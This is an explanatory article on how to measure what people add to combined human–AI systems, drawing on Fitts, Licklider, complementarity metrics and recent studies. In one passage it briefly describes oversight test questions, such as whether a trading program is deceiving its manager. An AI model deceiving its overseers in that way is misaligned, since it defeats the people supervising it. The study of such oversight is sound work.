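# What people add to combined human–AI systems

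## What does it mean to say that people remain central?

A joint system is one or more people and one or more AI systems producing a result together. A doctor who reads scans with a detection program is part of one, and so is a programmer who hands a task to an AI agent and reviews the resulting code. Psychologists have studied such arrangements since at least the early 1950s, when the machines were autopilots and radar displays. The subject became pressing again when AI systems began to do specialists' work as well as the specialists did, because it was then less obvious what the person added. Companies, professional bodies and researchers often answer that people "remain central", but they mean different things by this, and experiments can test only some of these meanings.

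### Two baselines

To find out what a person adds to a combined system, one has to know how well the AI does the task alone. The other baseline is how well the human does it alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gave the two comparisons the names that many researchers now use. Augmentation means that the joint system does better than the human alone. Synergy, which some writers call complementarity, means that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

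Suppose a club newsletter contains 100 misprints. The editor alone finds 70 of them, and an AI proofreader alone finds 80. If they find 90 together, that is synergy, because each caught misprints that the other missed. If they find 75 together, that is augmentation without synergy. The editor did better than she would have alone, but the newsletter would have had fewer misprints if she had simply accepted all the AI's corrections. Presumably she rejected some that were right.

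On average, studies find the second outcome. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. Joint systems beat the human alone by about half a standard deviation but fell about a third of a standard deviation short of the better of the human or the AI alone. Only 171 of the comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of the published evidence that people "do better with AI" cannot show whether the AI would have done better by itself.

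### Three senses of "central"

People are central in the performance sense if the joint system performs better than the AI alone. They are central in the aims sense if the system works towards goals they chose. They are central in the authority sense if their decision is the one that takes effect, so that they can approve, refuse or stop an action. In most skilled work, the same people have been central in all three senses. The senior surgeon, for example, was the best operator in the room, agreed the purpose of the operation with the patient, and made the final decision. People can be central in one sense without being central in the others, though this is easy to overlook.

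A warehouse worker might fetch whatever a routing program tells him to fetch. The warehouse needs him because robots cannot yet grip everything on the shelves, but he can't set or change the targets or the route. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described the same role in the control systems of his day. Their operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines".

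A saver might tell an automated fund which industries to avoid and when she will want the money, then lock her savings in for twenty years. She sets the aims, but she adds nothing to the returns and cannot stop a single trade. A person can also have authority without setting the aims or improving the results. For example, the law might require an official to sign every benefit decision before anyone is paid, even though a ministry sets the criteria and the program that drafts the decisions makes fewer mistakes than she does, so her corrections lower its accuracy on balance.

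Somebody at the ministry did choose those criteria, but "people" is ambiguous. The claim that people remain central may be about the individual at the desk, a profession, or humanity as a whole, and it can be true of one of these but not another. A hospital that no longer needed its doctors' diagnoses could still pursue goals that its patients and trustees had chosen, though that would be little consolation to the doctors.

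A person can be necessary to a combined system and still be dependent on the AI. She is dependent when she cannot do the task without it, judge the result without it or withdraw from the arrangement. Licklider opened his essay with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree, so neither can leave. A taxi driver who has forgotten the streets is in much the same position with his navigation app. He still has to steer, but he cannot find the address without the app.

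### Fitts's list

The best-known attempt to divide work between people and machines by ability came out of air traffic control. In 1951 ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on what human operators should do in future systems. They considered four arrangements, from full automation to a system in which people kept most of the critical tasks and machines supplied better displays and calculations. To choose among them, they asked what people and machines each did better. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) lists their answers in eleven items, which engineers still cite as the Fitts list.

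| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
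| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors explained the less obvious entries. They used "judgment" to mean drawing on past cases that resemble the present one without matching it, as an experienced controller does in an emergency he has never faced. They used "inductive reasoning" to mean forming a new principle from many observations. Their example was the original idea behind Einstein's theory, and they wrote that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could reason this way.

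Every item on the list is an ability, so the list supports centrality only in the performance sense, and only until somebody builds a better machine. The psychologists compared people with "present-day machines" and admitted that they could not foresee what later ones would do. They leaned against giving people central authority, arguing that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who has not been following the traffic, they added, cannot make sensible decisions when the equipment fails. They wanted machines to monitor people instead, with equipment that would prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They also warned that a pilot who relies too heavily on the autopilot may lose some skill at manual control. Anyone who now proposes to keep people central by having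 them monitor an automatic system has to answer the 75-year-old objection that people make poor monitors.

### Licklider's partnership, and its expected end

In 1957 Licklider kept track of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting figures into comparable form, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. In one case, a comparison that took him seconds first required several hours of calculation. He inferred that machines could do most of a researcher's daily work. In the partnership he foresaw, people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work in between. People would also deal with very improbable situations for which the program had no routine.

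Licklider did not expect people to remain central forever. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then considered exclusively theirs, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". But he expected "a fairly long interim" of joint work first. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. By Licklider's reckoning, that left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He also qualified his claim that people would supply the goals, saying they would do so "at least in the early years".

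### What machines have taken over

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, presented the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. The respondents judged that machines had overtaken people in detection, perception and long-term memory, which are half of the abilities the list had credited to people. The survey measured opinion rather than performance, but this judgment is hard to dispute given modern sensors, image recognition and databases.

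The other half has not held up well since. Training a neural network is close to what Fitts meant by induction, because the network learns general regularities from many examples, so the claim that no machine can do it is out of date. On judgment, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) traces how quickly AI systems passed experts on tasks with clear answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65 per cent and the best model scored 39 per cent. Within roughly a year, models had passed the specialists. The paper also lists competition mathematics and structured medical diagnosis among these tasks.

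Margondai and colleagues still judged people better at solving genuinely novel problems, staying reliable over long tasks and knowing when they are wrong. Flexibility, the remaining item in Fitts's human column, belongs somewhere among these strengths. But much of the evidence Margondai and colleagues use concerns systems from 2025 or earlier, and they note that the human lead has been shrinking benchmark by benchmark. This evidence is therefore weak support for a claim about the end of 2026. The human lead in physical work looks more secure, as they cite a 2026 figure showing that robots succeed at 12 per cent of real household tasks. Fitts's list does not include that kind of dexterity among human strengths.

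Licklider's list has held up only in part. He thought people would remember that so-and-so had done relevant work around 1947 and which journals might have printed it, which any search engine now does. He expected computers to have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, but their role there is no longer secondary. Margondai and colleagues would move people towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing the work, which is roughly Licklider's scheme without forming hypotheses. Checking results is an ability, and machines may come to do it better than people. One can measure whether a program picks better hypotheses than a chemist does, but it is much less clear how to measure whether it picks better goals, unless somebody has already settled what the goals are for.

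### Who claims centrality now, and in which sense

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, prefers "AI" to stand for "augmented intelligence". According to the AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, the term emphasizes an assistive role, with a design that "enhances human intelligence rather than replaces it". This is a clear enough statement of how doctors want to use the technology, and it belongs mostly to the authority sense, in which the doctor decides and the program assists. It does not imply that the doctor improves the result, because augmenting only means doing better than the human alone. The newsletter editor did that while making the proofreader's work worse.

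In the AMA's announcement of its first policy on AI, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld made a stronger claim, that combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician" can advance care "in a way that outperforms what either can do alone". This is close to the definition of synergy, and because it is a claim about performance, trials can support or refute it. Doctors now dispute it in print. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article by Emanuel and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, reports their view that AI alone may soon outperform physicians, whether or not they use AI, at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. In the AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, Ehrenfeld also said that medicine has a human component "which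 cannot be replaced". He might mean that no machine will do the job as well, or that patients are owed a person whatever machines can do. Trial results could refute only the first reading.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, wrote that if building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, required humanity to give up control of its future, they would prefer never to build it. They want humanity as a whole to remain central in the aims and authority senses, and they make no claim about performance. Evidence that people cannot direct or stop something so much more capable than themselves would weaken their position, but proof that AI alone beats every joint system would not, because they already assume that machines may outperform people. They propose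 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

One current claim fits none of the three senses. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that it would be "unfulfilling" (quoted in The Decoder). A person could accept that people add nothing to the result and still agree with them, because their objection is to what a fully automated life would be like.

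Behind all these claims lie a few things that a person might contribute to a joint system:

- Information that the AI has not received, such as what a patient let slip on the way out of the door.
- A different pattern of error. Someone who is wrong more often than the AI can still help, provided she is wrong about different cases and there is some way to tell which.
- The choice of problems, that is, what is worth working on in the first place.
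- Goals: what the result is for, and what would count as a good one.
- Responsibility, in the sense of somebody who answers for the outcome and whom others can blame, sue or dismiss.
- Being human, as a good in itself. A patient may want to hear bad news from a person, and the person may want to be the one who does the work.

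## How can a person's contribution be measured?

A person who has information the AI lacks, or who makes mistakes on different cases, should affect the combined system's results. Measuring that effect requires a set of cases with known right answers, so the measures below cover centrality only in the performance sense. They leave out the contribution of deciding what counts as a right answer.

### A hundred cases

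Suppose an insurance assessor and an AI both judge whether each of 100 claims is fraudulent, without seeing each other's answers, and investigators later find out which claims were fraudulent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessor right** | 62 | 8 |
| **Assessor wrong** | 18 | 12 |

Of 100 claims, the AI judges 80 correctly and the assessor 70. She is right about 8 claims that the AI gets wrong, which her employer might overlook if it decided whether to keep her on those scores alone. These 8 per cent are the opportunity. If her answer always prevailed, she would replace 18 of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, so the overruling loss is 18 per cent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines both quantities and calls the second "risk".

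An oracle is an imaginary chooser that picks the right answer whenever the AI or the assessor has it. It fails only on the 12 claims that both got wrong, so its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, here 80 + 8 = 88. It gets 8 more claims right than the AI, the ones only the assessor got right, and 18 more than the assessor, the ones only the AI got right. The greatest possible gain over the better party is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the overruling loss, here 8.

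Real choosers do worse. Say the assessor may overrule the AI whenever she feels sure, and in doing so corrects 6 of its errors but replaces 9 of its correct answers with wrong ones. Then:

joint accuracy = AI accuracy + errors corrected − correct answers lost = 80 + 6 − 9 = 77

She found three quarters of the available corrections, but the combined result was still worse than the AI's alone. It was better than the 70 she got on her own, so this is augmentation without synergy, as with the newsletter editor.

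Overruling the AI improves her results only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements in which she does it. She is right in only 8 of all 26 disagreements, or 31 per cent, so she needs some way of telling when to overrule. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of this. If the joint system always keeps an answer on which both parties agree, it beats both of them exactly when two conditions hold. Siding with the person against the AI must correct more errors than it introduces, and so must siding with the AI against the person. The assessor meets the second condition, since deferring to the AI corrected 9 of her errors and replaced only 2 of her right answers with wrong ones. She fails the first, since overruling the AI corrected 6 errors and introduced 9. Radiologists in one of the clinical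 data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed also failed the first condition. Reading knee scans with a simulated AI, they stuck to a correct reading against a wrong AI 202 times, and to a wrong reading against a correct AI 238 times.

All these counts may change if the person sees the AI's answer before giving her own. Working alone, the assessor is right on 62 of the 80 claims that the AI gets right and on 8 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Suppose that when she sees the AI's answer first, she is right on 72 of the 80 and 4 of the 20. Her score rises from 70 to 76, but the opportunity halves and the oracle's score drops from 88 to 84. For this reason, Shi and colleagues score people separately on the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong. With both kinds of assistance they tried, people did better on the first group and worse on the second, as in this example.

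### How far the errors overlap

The opportunity depends on how much the assessor's errors overlap with the AI's, as well as on the scores of 80 and 70. If her errors were independent of the AI's, she would be right on 70 per cent of the 20 claims the AI gets wrong, as she is on claims in general. The opportunity would then be 14 and the oracle would score 94.

It is only 8 because the errors overlap. Independent errors would coincide on 30 per cent of 20 per cent of the claims, which is 6, and in fact they coincide on 12. The excess of 6 comes straight off the opportunity: 14 − 6 = 8. Statisticians call this excess, written as 0.06, the covariance of the two sets of errors. To turn it into a correlation, one divides by the two standard deviations:

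error correlation = 0.06 ÷ (√(0.3 × 0.7) × √(0.2 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.33

A correlation of zero would mean that the errors are independent. Some positive correlation is normal, because hard cases tend to be hard for everybody. With the same two scores, the opportunity could be as low as 0, if the assessor missed everything the AI missed, or as high as 20, if she and the AI never erred on the same claim. A training course that raised her score by teaching her to reason like the AI could therefore leave her with less to contribute.

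### Why opportunity is not yet a contribution

If a coin flip replaced the assessor, it would be right on about 10 of the AI's 20 errors, because a coin is right half the time on yes-or-no questions. The coin therefore has a larger opportunity than the assessor. An oracle choosing between the coin and the AI would score about 90, but only because it already has the answers.

Opportunity is thus the most a person could contribute, and some of it may be luck. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, a 2026 paper, compares specially trained language models with senior experts on 89 items. The models were right on 63 per cent of the items, and at least one party was right on 78 per cent. The paper describes the 15-point difference as a retrospective bound, not a usable rule for routing items between the models and the experts.

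Unlike the coin's answers, the assessor's answers carry information that the AI's do not, and this helps in judging how far to trust the AI. When she agrees with the AI, it is right on 62 claims out of 74, or 84 per cent. When she disagrees, it is right on 18 out of 26, or 69 per cent. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the coin agrees with it.

### Testing whether an expert knows more than the data

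Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for this kind of knowledge. It asks whether an expert's judgments reflect anything beyond the recorded data that an algorithm could use. The test works on past cases whose outcomes are known:

1. Pair up cases that look identical in the recorded data.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the expert's two judgments, so that each case gets the judgment she made about the other.
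3. Count the errors in the shuffled record. Repeat the shuffle, say, 1,000 times.
4. Compare the expert's real record with the shuffled ones.

One way to test whether a person uses information beyond the recorded data is to repeatedly shuffle her judgments between cases that look identical in that data. If she used only the recorded data, any difference between her judgments of two such cases was noise, so her real record should be no better than the shuffled ones. If it is better than nearly all of them, she was probably drawing on something else.

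Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. To help decide whom to admit, doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for signs such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or come back after being sent home. By that standard, the doctors were right 55 per cent of the time. They admitted 86 per cent of patients, but only about 42 per cent of all patients turned out to need it. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time and caught 98 per cent of the serious cases, compared with 99 per cent for the doctors.

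The doctors passed the test easily, although a comparison of accuracy would favour the score. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine items used to calculate the score. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions changed nothing, because the two decisions were the same or the two patients had the same outcome. Swapping made the doctors' record worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. If the doctors had known nothing useful beyond the nine items, the split would have been roughly even.

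The doctors' extra knowledge might be mundane. For instance, the score leaves out blood-thinning drugs, which a doctor can ask about. Nine items are also very little data by present standards, and an AI that reads the full notes, or a transcript of the conversation, might have everything the doctors had. Checking this would mean repeating the test with all of that counted as recorded data. But hardly any two patients would then match, and Alur and colleagues say that their procedure does not extend naturally to such rich records. An easier variant replaces the data with the AI's own prediction, and shows whether the expert adds anything to that particular AI. The test also ignores that admission can change what happens to a patient. And passing it shows only that the expert has extra information, not how useful that information is.

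### What the information is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, put a value on it. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who has studied the past and knows how often each combination of signals went with each outcome. The value of a signal is the amount by which her average payoff rises when she gets it. In symbols, if R is that average payoff, D the decisions already available and V the new signal:

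value of V on top of D = R(D and V) − R(D)

Their running example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50. Suppose it rains on three days in ten. Someone with no other information should leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 30. Suppose she can also look at the sky, half of all days are cloudy, and it rains on half of the cloudy days and a tenth of the clear ones. She should then carry the umbrella only when it is cloudy, which reduces her average loss by 12.5, to 17.5. If she already follows a forecast that accounts for the clouds, looking at the sky doesn't reduce her loss any further.

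Either party's answers can serve as the signal. With the AI's answers as D and the person's as V, the formula gives what the person adds to the AI. For the insurance assessor, the result is zero if accuracy is all that matters and neither she nor the AI errs more on fraudulent claims than on honest ones. When they disagree, the AI is right 69 per cent of the time, so the ideal decision-maker follows the AI on every claim and scores 80. Her bare yes or no therefore adds nothing to the AI's accuracy, even though she passes a test of the kind Alur and colleagues devised. Her reasons, or a note of how sure she was, might add something.

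The value of the assessor's contribution changes with the payoff. Suppose the company can send a claim to an investigator who is always right but whose fee cancels a quarter of the benefit of a correct answer. Each referral is then worth 0.75, less than the 0.80 the company can expect from the AI, so without the assessor it would refer nothing. With her, it should refer the 26 claims on which she and the AI disagree, which raises its total from 80 to 62 + 26 × 0.75 = 81.5. She adds these 1.5 points only by showing the company which claims to refer, since it never adopts her answer over the AI's.

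Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to existing data on deepfake detection and chest X-rays. In deepfake detection, the AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the value of all the information available. People's own judgments contained about 15 per cent, rising to about 30 per cent after they saw the AI's predictions, so they left more than half of the predictions' value unused. For chest X-rays, radiologists' reports and each of five image-reading models contained useful information that the other lacked.

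To check that the measure predicts real gains, the researchers gave people one of two AIs to help them guess house prices. The two were about equally accurate, but one used details of the houses that people could not interpret. That one cut people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. The difference is small, given that the researchers had designed the AIs to produce it. The measure gives what an ideal user could gain, and real users may gain much less.

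### The "No Free Lunch" theorem

The ideal decision-maker has a record of how the person's and the AI's past answers related to each other, but often no such record exists. A doctor without one may have to decide what to do when the AI puts the chance of a tumour at 80 per cent and she puts it nearer 30. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that almost no rule for combining the two answers in such cases is safe to use in every setting.

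The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which the aim is to be right as often as possible. Each party states a probability of "yes", and each is calibrated, which means that, for example, 70 per cent of the cases to which it gives 70 per cent turn out to be "yes". A rule chooses an answer using only the stated probabilities, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it does at least as well as the *less* accurate party in every possible setting. The theorem shows that every rule meeting this weak requirement in effect always follows the same party. The one real exception is that it may switch when another party is completely certain.

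A second invented set of claims shows what goes wrong.

| Claims | Assessor's probability of fraud | AI's probability of fraud | Actually fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 4 |

An assessor and an AI both give calibrated probabilities of fraud for the same 120 claims. Each gives 90 per cent to 100 claims, of which 90 are fraudulent, and 20 per cent to the other 20, of which 4 are. Each alone is right on 106 claims. They disagree on 20 claims, none of which is fraudulent, so whichever gives 90 per cent is wrong every time. Following the more confident estimate therefore gets 96 claims right, ten fewer than either alone, and averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. The assessor's 90 per cent is accurate over all the claims to which she gives it, but not over those to which the AI gives 20 per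 cent.

Anyone who had kept a record of past claims would have noticed that every disagreement here involved an honest claim, and could have got 116 right. Under the theorem, no rule that really uses both parties is safe everywhere, but a given rule may still work very well in a given office. Peng and colleagues name two conditions that earlier successes relied on. Some methods learn from joint records, as this one would. Others need independent errors, as does the theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician Condorcet, in which a majority of jurors is more often right than any one of them. A person and an AI cannot normally guarantee that their errors are independent, so learning from joint records is the better hope.

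The exception for certainty also suggests a modest division of labour, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to stop errors it is certain about. Stepping in when only 95 per cent sure is not guaranteed to help. The theorem does not cover people who do more than state a probability, for example by telling each other what they have seen.

### Information and capability

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces useful differences between a person and an AI to two sources. One is information, as when a radiologist has spoken to the patient and the AI has only the scan. The other is capability, as when both have the same material but process it differently.

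They also divide the possible improvement into two parts. The AI in the first example made 20 errors, so a partner could add at most 20 correct answers. Of these, 8 are "inherent" potential, which the joint system could realize just by picking the assessor's answer. The other 12 are "collaborative" potential, because neither party had the right answer and they would have to work it out together. For example, a radiologist might suspect a malignant tumour where the AI finds no cancer, then compare the patient's history with the region the AI marked and conclude that the tumour is benign.

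In the first experiment, people estimated house prices with help from an AI that had each house's address, size and number of rooms. The AI's average error was about $163,000. Participants who saw the same data and the AI's estimate reduced the error to $160,000, which is not a reliable improvement. Participants who also saw a photograph of the house reduced it to $148,000.

The second experiment varied what the AI was good at. Participants sorted distorted pictures into categories with one of two AIs, an ordinary one and one trained to do well on pictures that people find hard. Each AI was wrong on 27 per cent of the pictures. The joint error rate was 25 per cent with the ordinary AI and 15 per cent with the other. The experiment used only 15 pictures, chosen so that the two AIs would tie, but it is good evidence that an AI's value as a partner can differ a lot from its value on its own.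 In both experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the inherent part. The collaborative part was negative on balance, meaning that participants lost more than they gained by thinking over the AI's answer.

Both sources of a person's contribution can change with the AI. Many current models accept photographs, so giving the house-price AI the pictures might remove the advantage people had from seeing them. An AI trained differently would make different errors for people to correct.

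The collaborative part also complicates the choice of benchmark. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) compares joint systems with the oracle. By that standard, the assessor and the AI would have to beat 88, which is impossible for a system that only chooses between their answers. The oracle is easier to beat with numerical estimates, because they can be averaged. If a house is worth $300,000, and the AI says $280,000 and the person says $330,000, their average of $305,000 is closer than either estimate. Most researchers use a lower benchmark, the better party's overall score, and so does the definition of synergy. A claim that people and AI "cannot achieve complementarity" may mean only that the benchmark was the oracle.

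### Compared with what?

The performance of "the AI alone" and "the human alone" can each be measured in more than one way. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put every question to their model 20 times and took the most common answer. Asking it once would take less computation and might give a baseline that is easier to beat. In the same study, individuals were right 44 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of a small group was right 50 per cent of the time. In one of Shi and colleagues' data sets, about seven people had answered each question without assistance and about three with it. The larger panel's votes were more accurate, which made the assistance look harmful until the researchers discarded the extra answers.

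A person's time also costs money. If adding a reviewer raises accuracy by two points, one should compare that gain with what the same money would have achieved if spent on a second AI, or on letting the first one work for longer. Suppose a second AI also gets 80 of the hundred insurance claims right and shares 12 errors with the first. It is right on the other 8 claims that the first AI gets wrong, so it could correct as many of the first AI's errors as the assessor could. Its errors are more closely correlated with the first AI's (0.5) than the assessor's are, but it makes fewer errors than the assessor.

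Studies differ on whether a person adds more than a second AI. Shi and colleagues paired two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, with each other and with groups of people. The models' errors correlated at 0.60 with each other and at about 0.41 with people's. An oracle that always chose the best available answer would have scored 75 per cent with the two models and 78 or 79 per cent with a model and people, so people offered more than a second AI did. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found the reverse in a tournament on predicting how well new ventures would do. Adding the best human expert to the best model brought no improvement, and the only pairing that helped was of two models, though the gain was marginal.

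A person's contribution can also be measured against a combination of machines. *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a 2026 study, tested people deciding how much stock to order. Its machine-only baseline was a language model working with a conventional ordering algorithm. People who worked with both did about 10 per cent better than either this baseline or people working with the algorithm alone, whichever performed better. This is more persuasive than outperforming the language model alone, because it shows that people added something the algorithm had not already supplied.

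### Dividing the credit

A result can't always be divided into a human share and an AI share. Suppose a patient mentions a recent trip abroad only to the nurse, and only the AI connects such a trip and an odd blood result with a rare infection. If either the nurse or the AI were removed, the patient would go home untreated. So if we measure a party's contribution by what would be lost without it, each contributed 100 per cent.

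The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, gives shares that add up to the total. Each party's share is the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. The nurse and the AI get half each. That may be a fair way to split a bonus, but no fact about the diagnosis makes each share half, and if the laboratory is counted as a third party, the shares become thirds. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses the method to divide credit among pieces of information, but states that this covers only information that somebody observed and recorded.

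The Shapley value can also mislead an organization that is deciding whether to keep someone. Suppose the insurance company would settle no claims correctly if it had neither the assessor nor the AI. The assessor alone scores 70, the AI alone 80, and the two together 77, so she adds 70 when she comes first and −3 when she comes second. Her average is 33.5, and the AI's is 43.5. She gets over two fifths of the credit for a result that would have been better without her. The company needs the −3 to decide whether she should go on overruling this AI, and the 70 to estimate how it would manage on a day when the AI is down, provided that she can still do the work unaided.

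## Do people and AI together do better than AI alone?

In experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, the combination has not, on average, done better than the AI alone. Some experiments did find clear gains, though, and newer ones show that people are often right where the AI is wrong. A dependable way of using those right answers is still mostly missing.

### The record up to 2023

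Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers and found 74 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The 74 papers came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so their results are not a guide to current models. They describe 106 experiments on tasks such as classifying images, spotting fake reviews and diagnosing disease.

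These experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers converted each comparison into an effect size called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores among participants), with a correction for small samples. Suppose people taking a test alone average 70 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and people taking it with an AI average 76.4. Then g is 0.64, and the average person with the AI would beat roughly three quarters of the people without it. A negative g means the joint system did worse than whatever it was compared with. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

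| Joint system compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the human and the AI | −0.23 |
| The human, in experiments where the human was better | +0.46 |
| The AI, in experiments where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Whether people improve on an AI's results can depend on the task. One experiment in the review used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone.

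Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That may be right, but the losses need less explaining than the gains. Someone who scores 55 per cent and usually takes the advice of an AI that scores 73 per cent will land between the two, even if she decides at random when to take it. But someone who scores 81 per cent has to choose well when to take the advice of a 73 per cent AI if the two together are to reach 90 per cent.

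The average of −0.23 also comes mostly from systems in which the AI gave its output and a person then made the final decision. Over 95 per cent of the joint systems worked this way. Only three experiments divided the work beforehand and assigned each part to either the person or the AI. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and results were somewhat better on creative tasks. Nearly all the variation among the results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The figure of +0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

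### Whether people had a chance to learn

Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and offered a possible reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after each case. Without feedback, it is hard to learn when to trust an AI, because its explanation can be just as fluent when its answer is wrong.

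The average g, relative to the better of the human or AI alone, was +0.30 when participants got both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they got explanations without feedback. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

This evidence is correlational. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that were easier to learn. The positive figure also rests on only 24 of the 370 effect sizes, and its plausible values range from −0.18 to +0.48, which includes no effect. The negative figure is firmer, with a range from −0.48 to −0.11. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development suggested in an October 2026 press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, that the earlier verdict was "overly pessimistic".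 A safer conclusion is that the earlier experiments hardly tested the favourable conditions.

Learning might also fail to produce synergy. In three studies that had recorded every answer, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow the AI when it was better than they were and there were useful signals to learn from. That brings a joint system closer to the AI's level, but not necessarily past it. Many jobs also provide no feedback to learn from. A loan officer, for instance, never finds out whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid.

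### Two tests with newer models

Two tests from 2026 used newer language models and recorded who was right on each question, which an average score doesn't show. Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested reading of long passages or graduate-level science, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and the people were 420 laypeople recruited online.

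The researchers set aside one group of questions on which the model scored 98.3 per cent, and tested their methods on 952 of the rest. The model got 68.9 per cent of these right, and the majority vote of the participants got 49.9 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a method that always chose correctly between the two would have scored about 78 per cent. The best method tested scored 69.3 per cent, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the model alone. The study was far too small to show whether that gain was more than luck.

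Shi and colleagues studied judgments that someone supervising an AI might have to make, such as whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether a trading program is deceiving its manager. They gathered 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, and counted the most common answer among three people as the answer of a "committee". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3 per cent of the questions and the unassisted committees on 62.5 per cent. The opportunity was 12.7 per cent, so the oracle scores 78.0 per cent. The overruling loss was 15.5 per cent.

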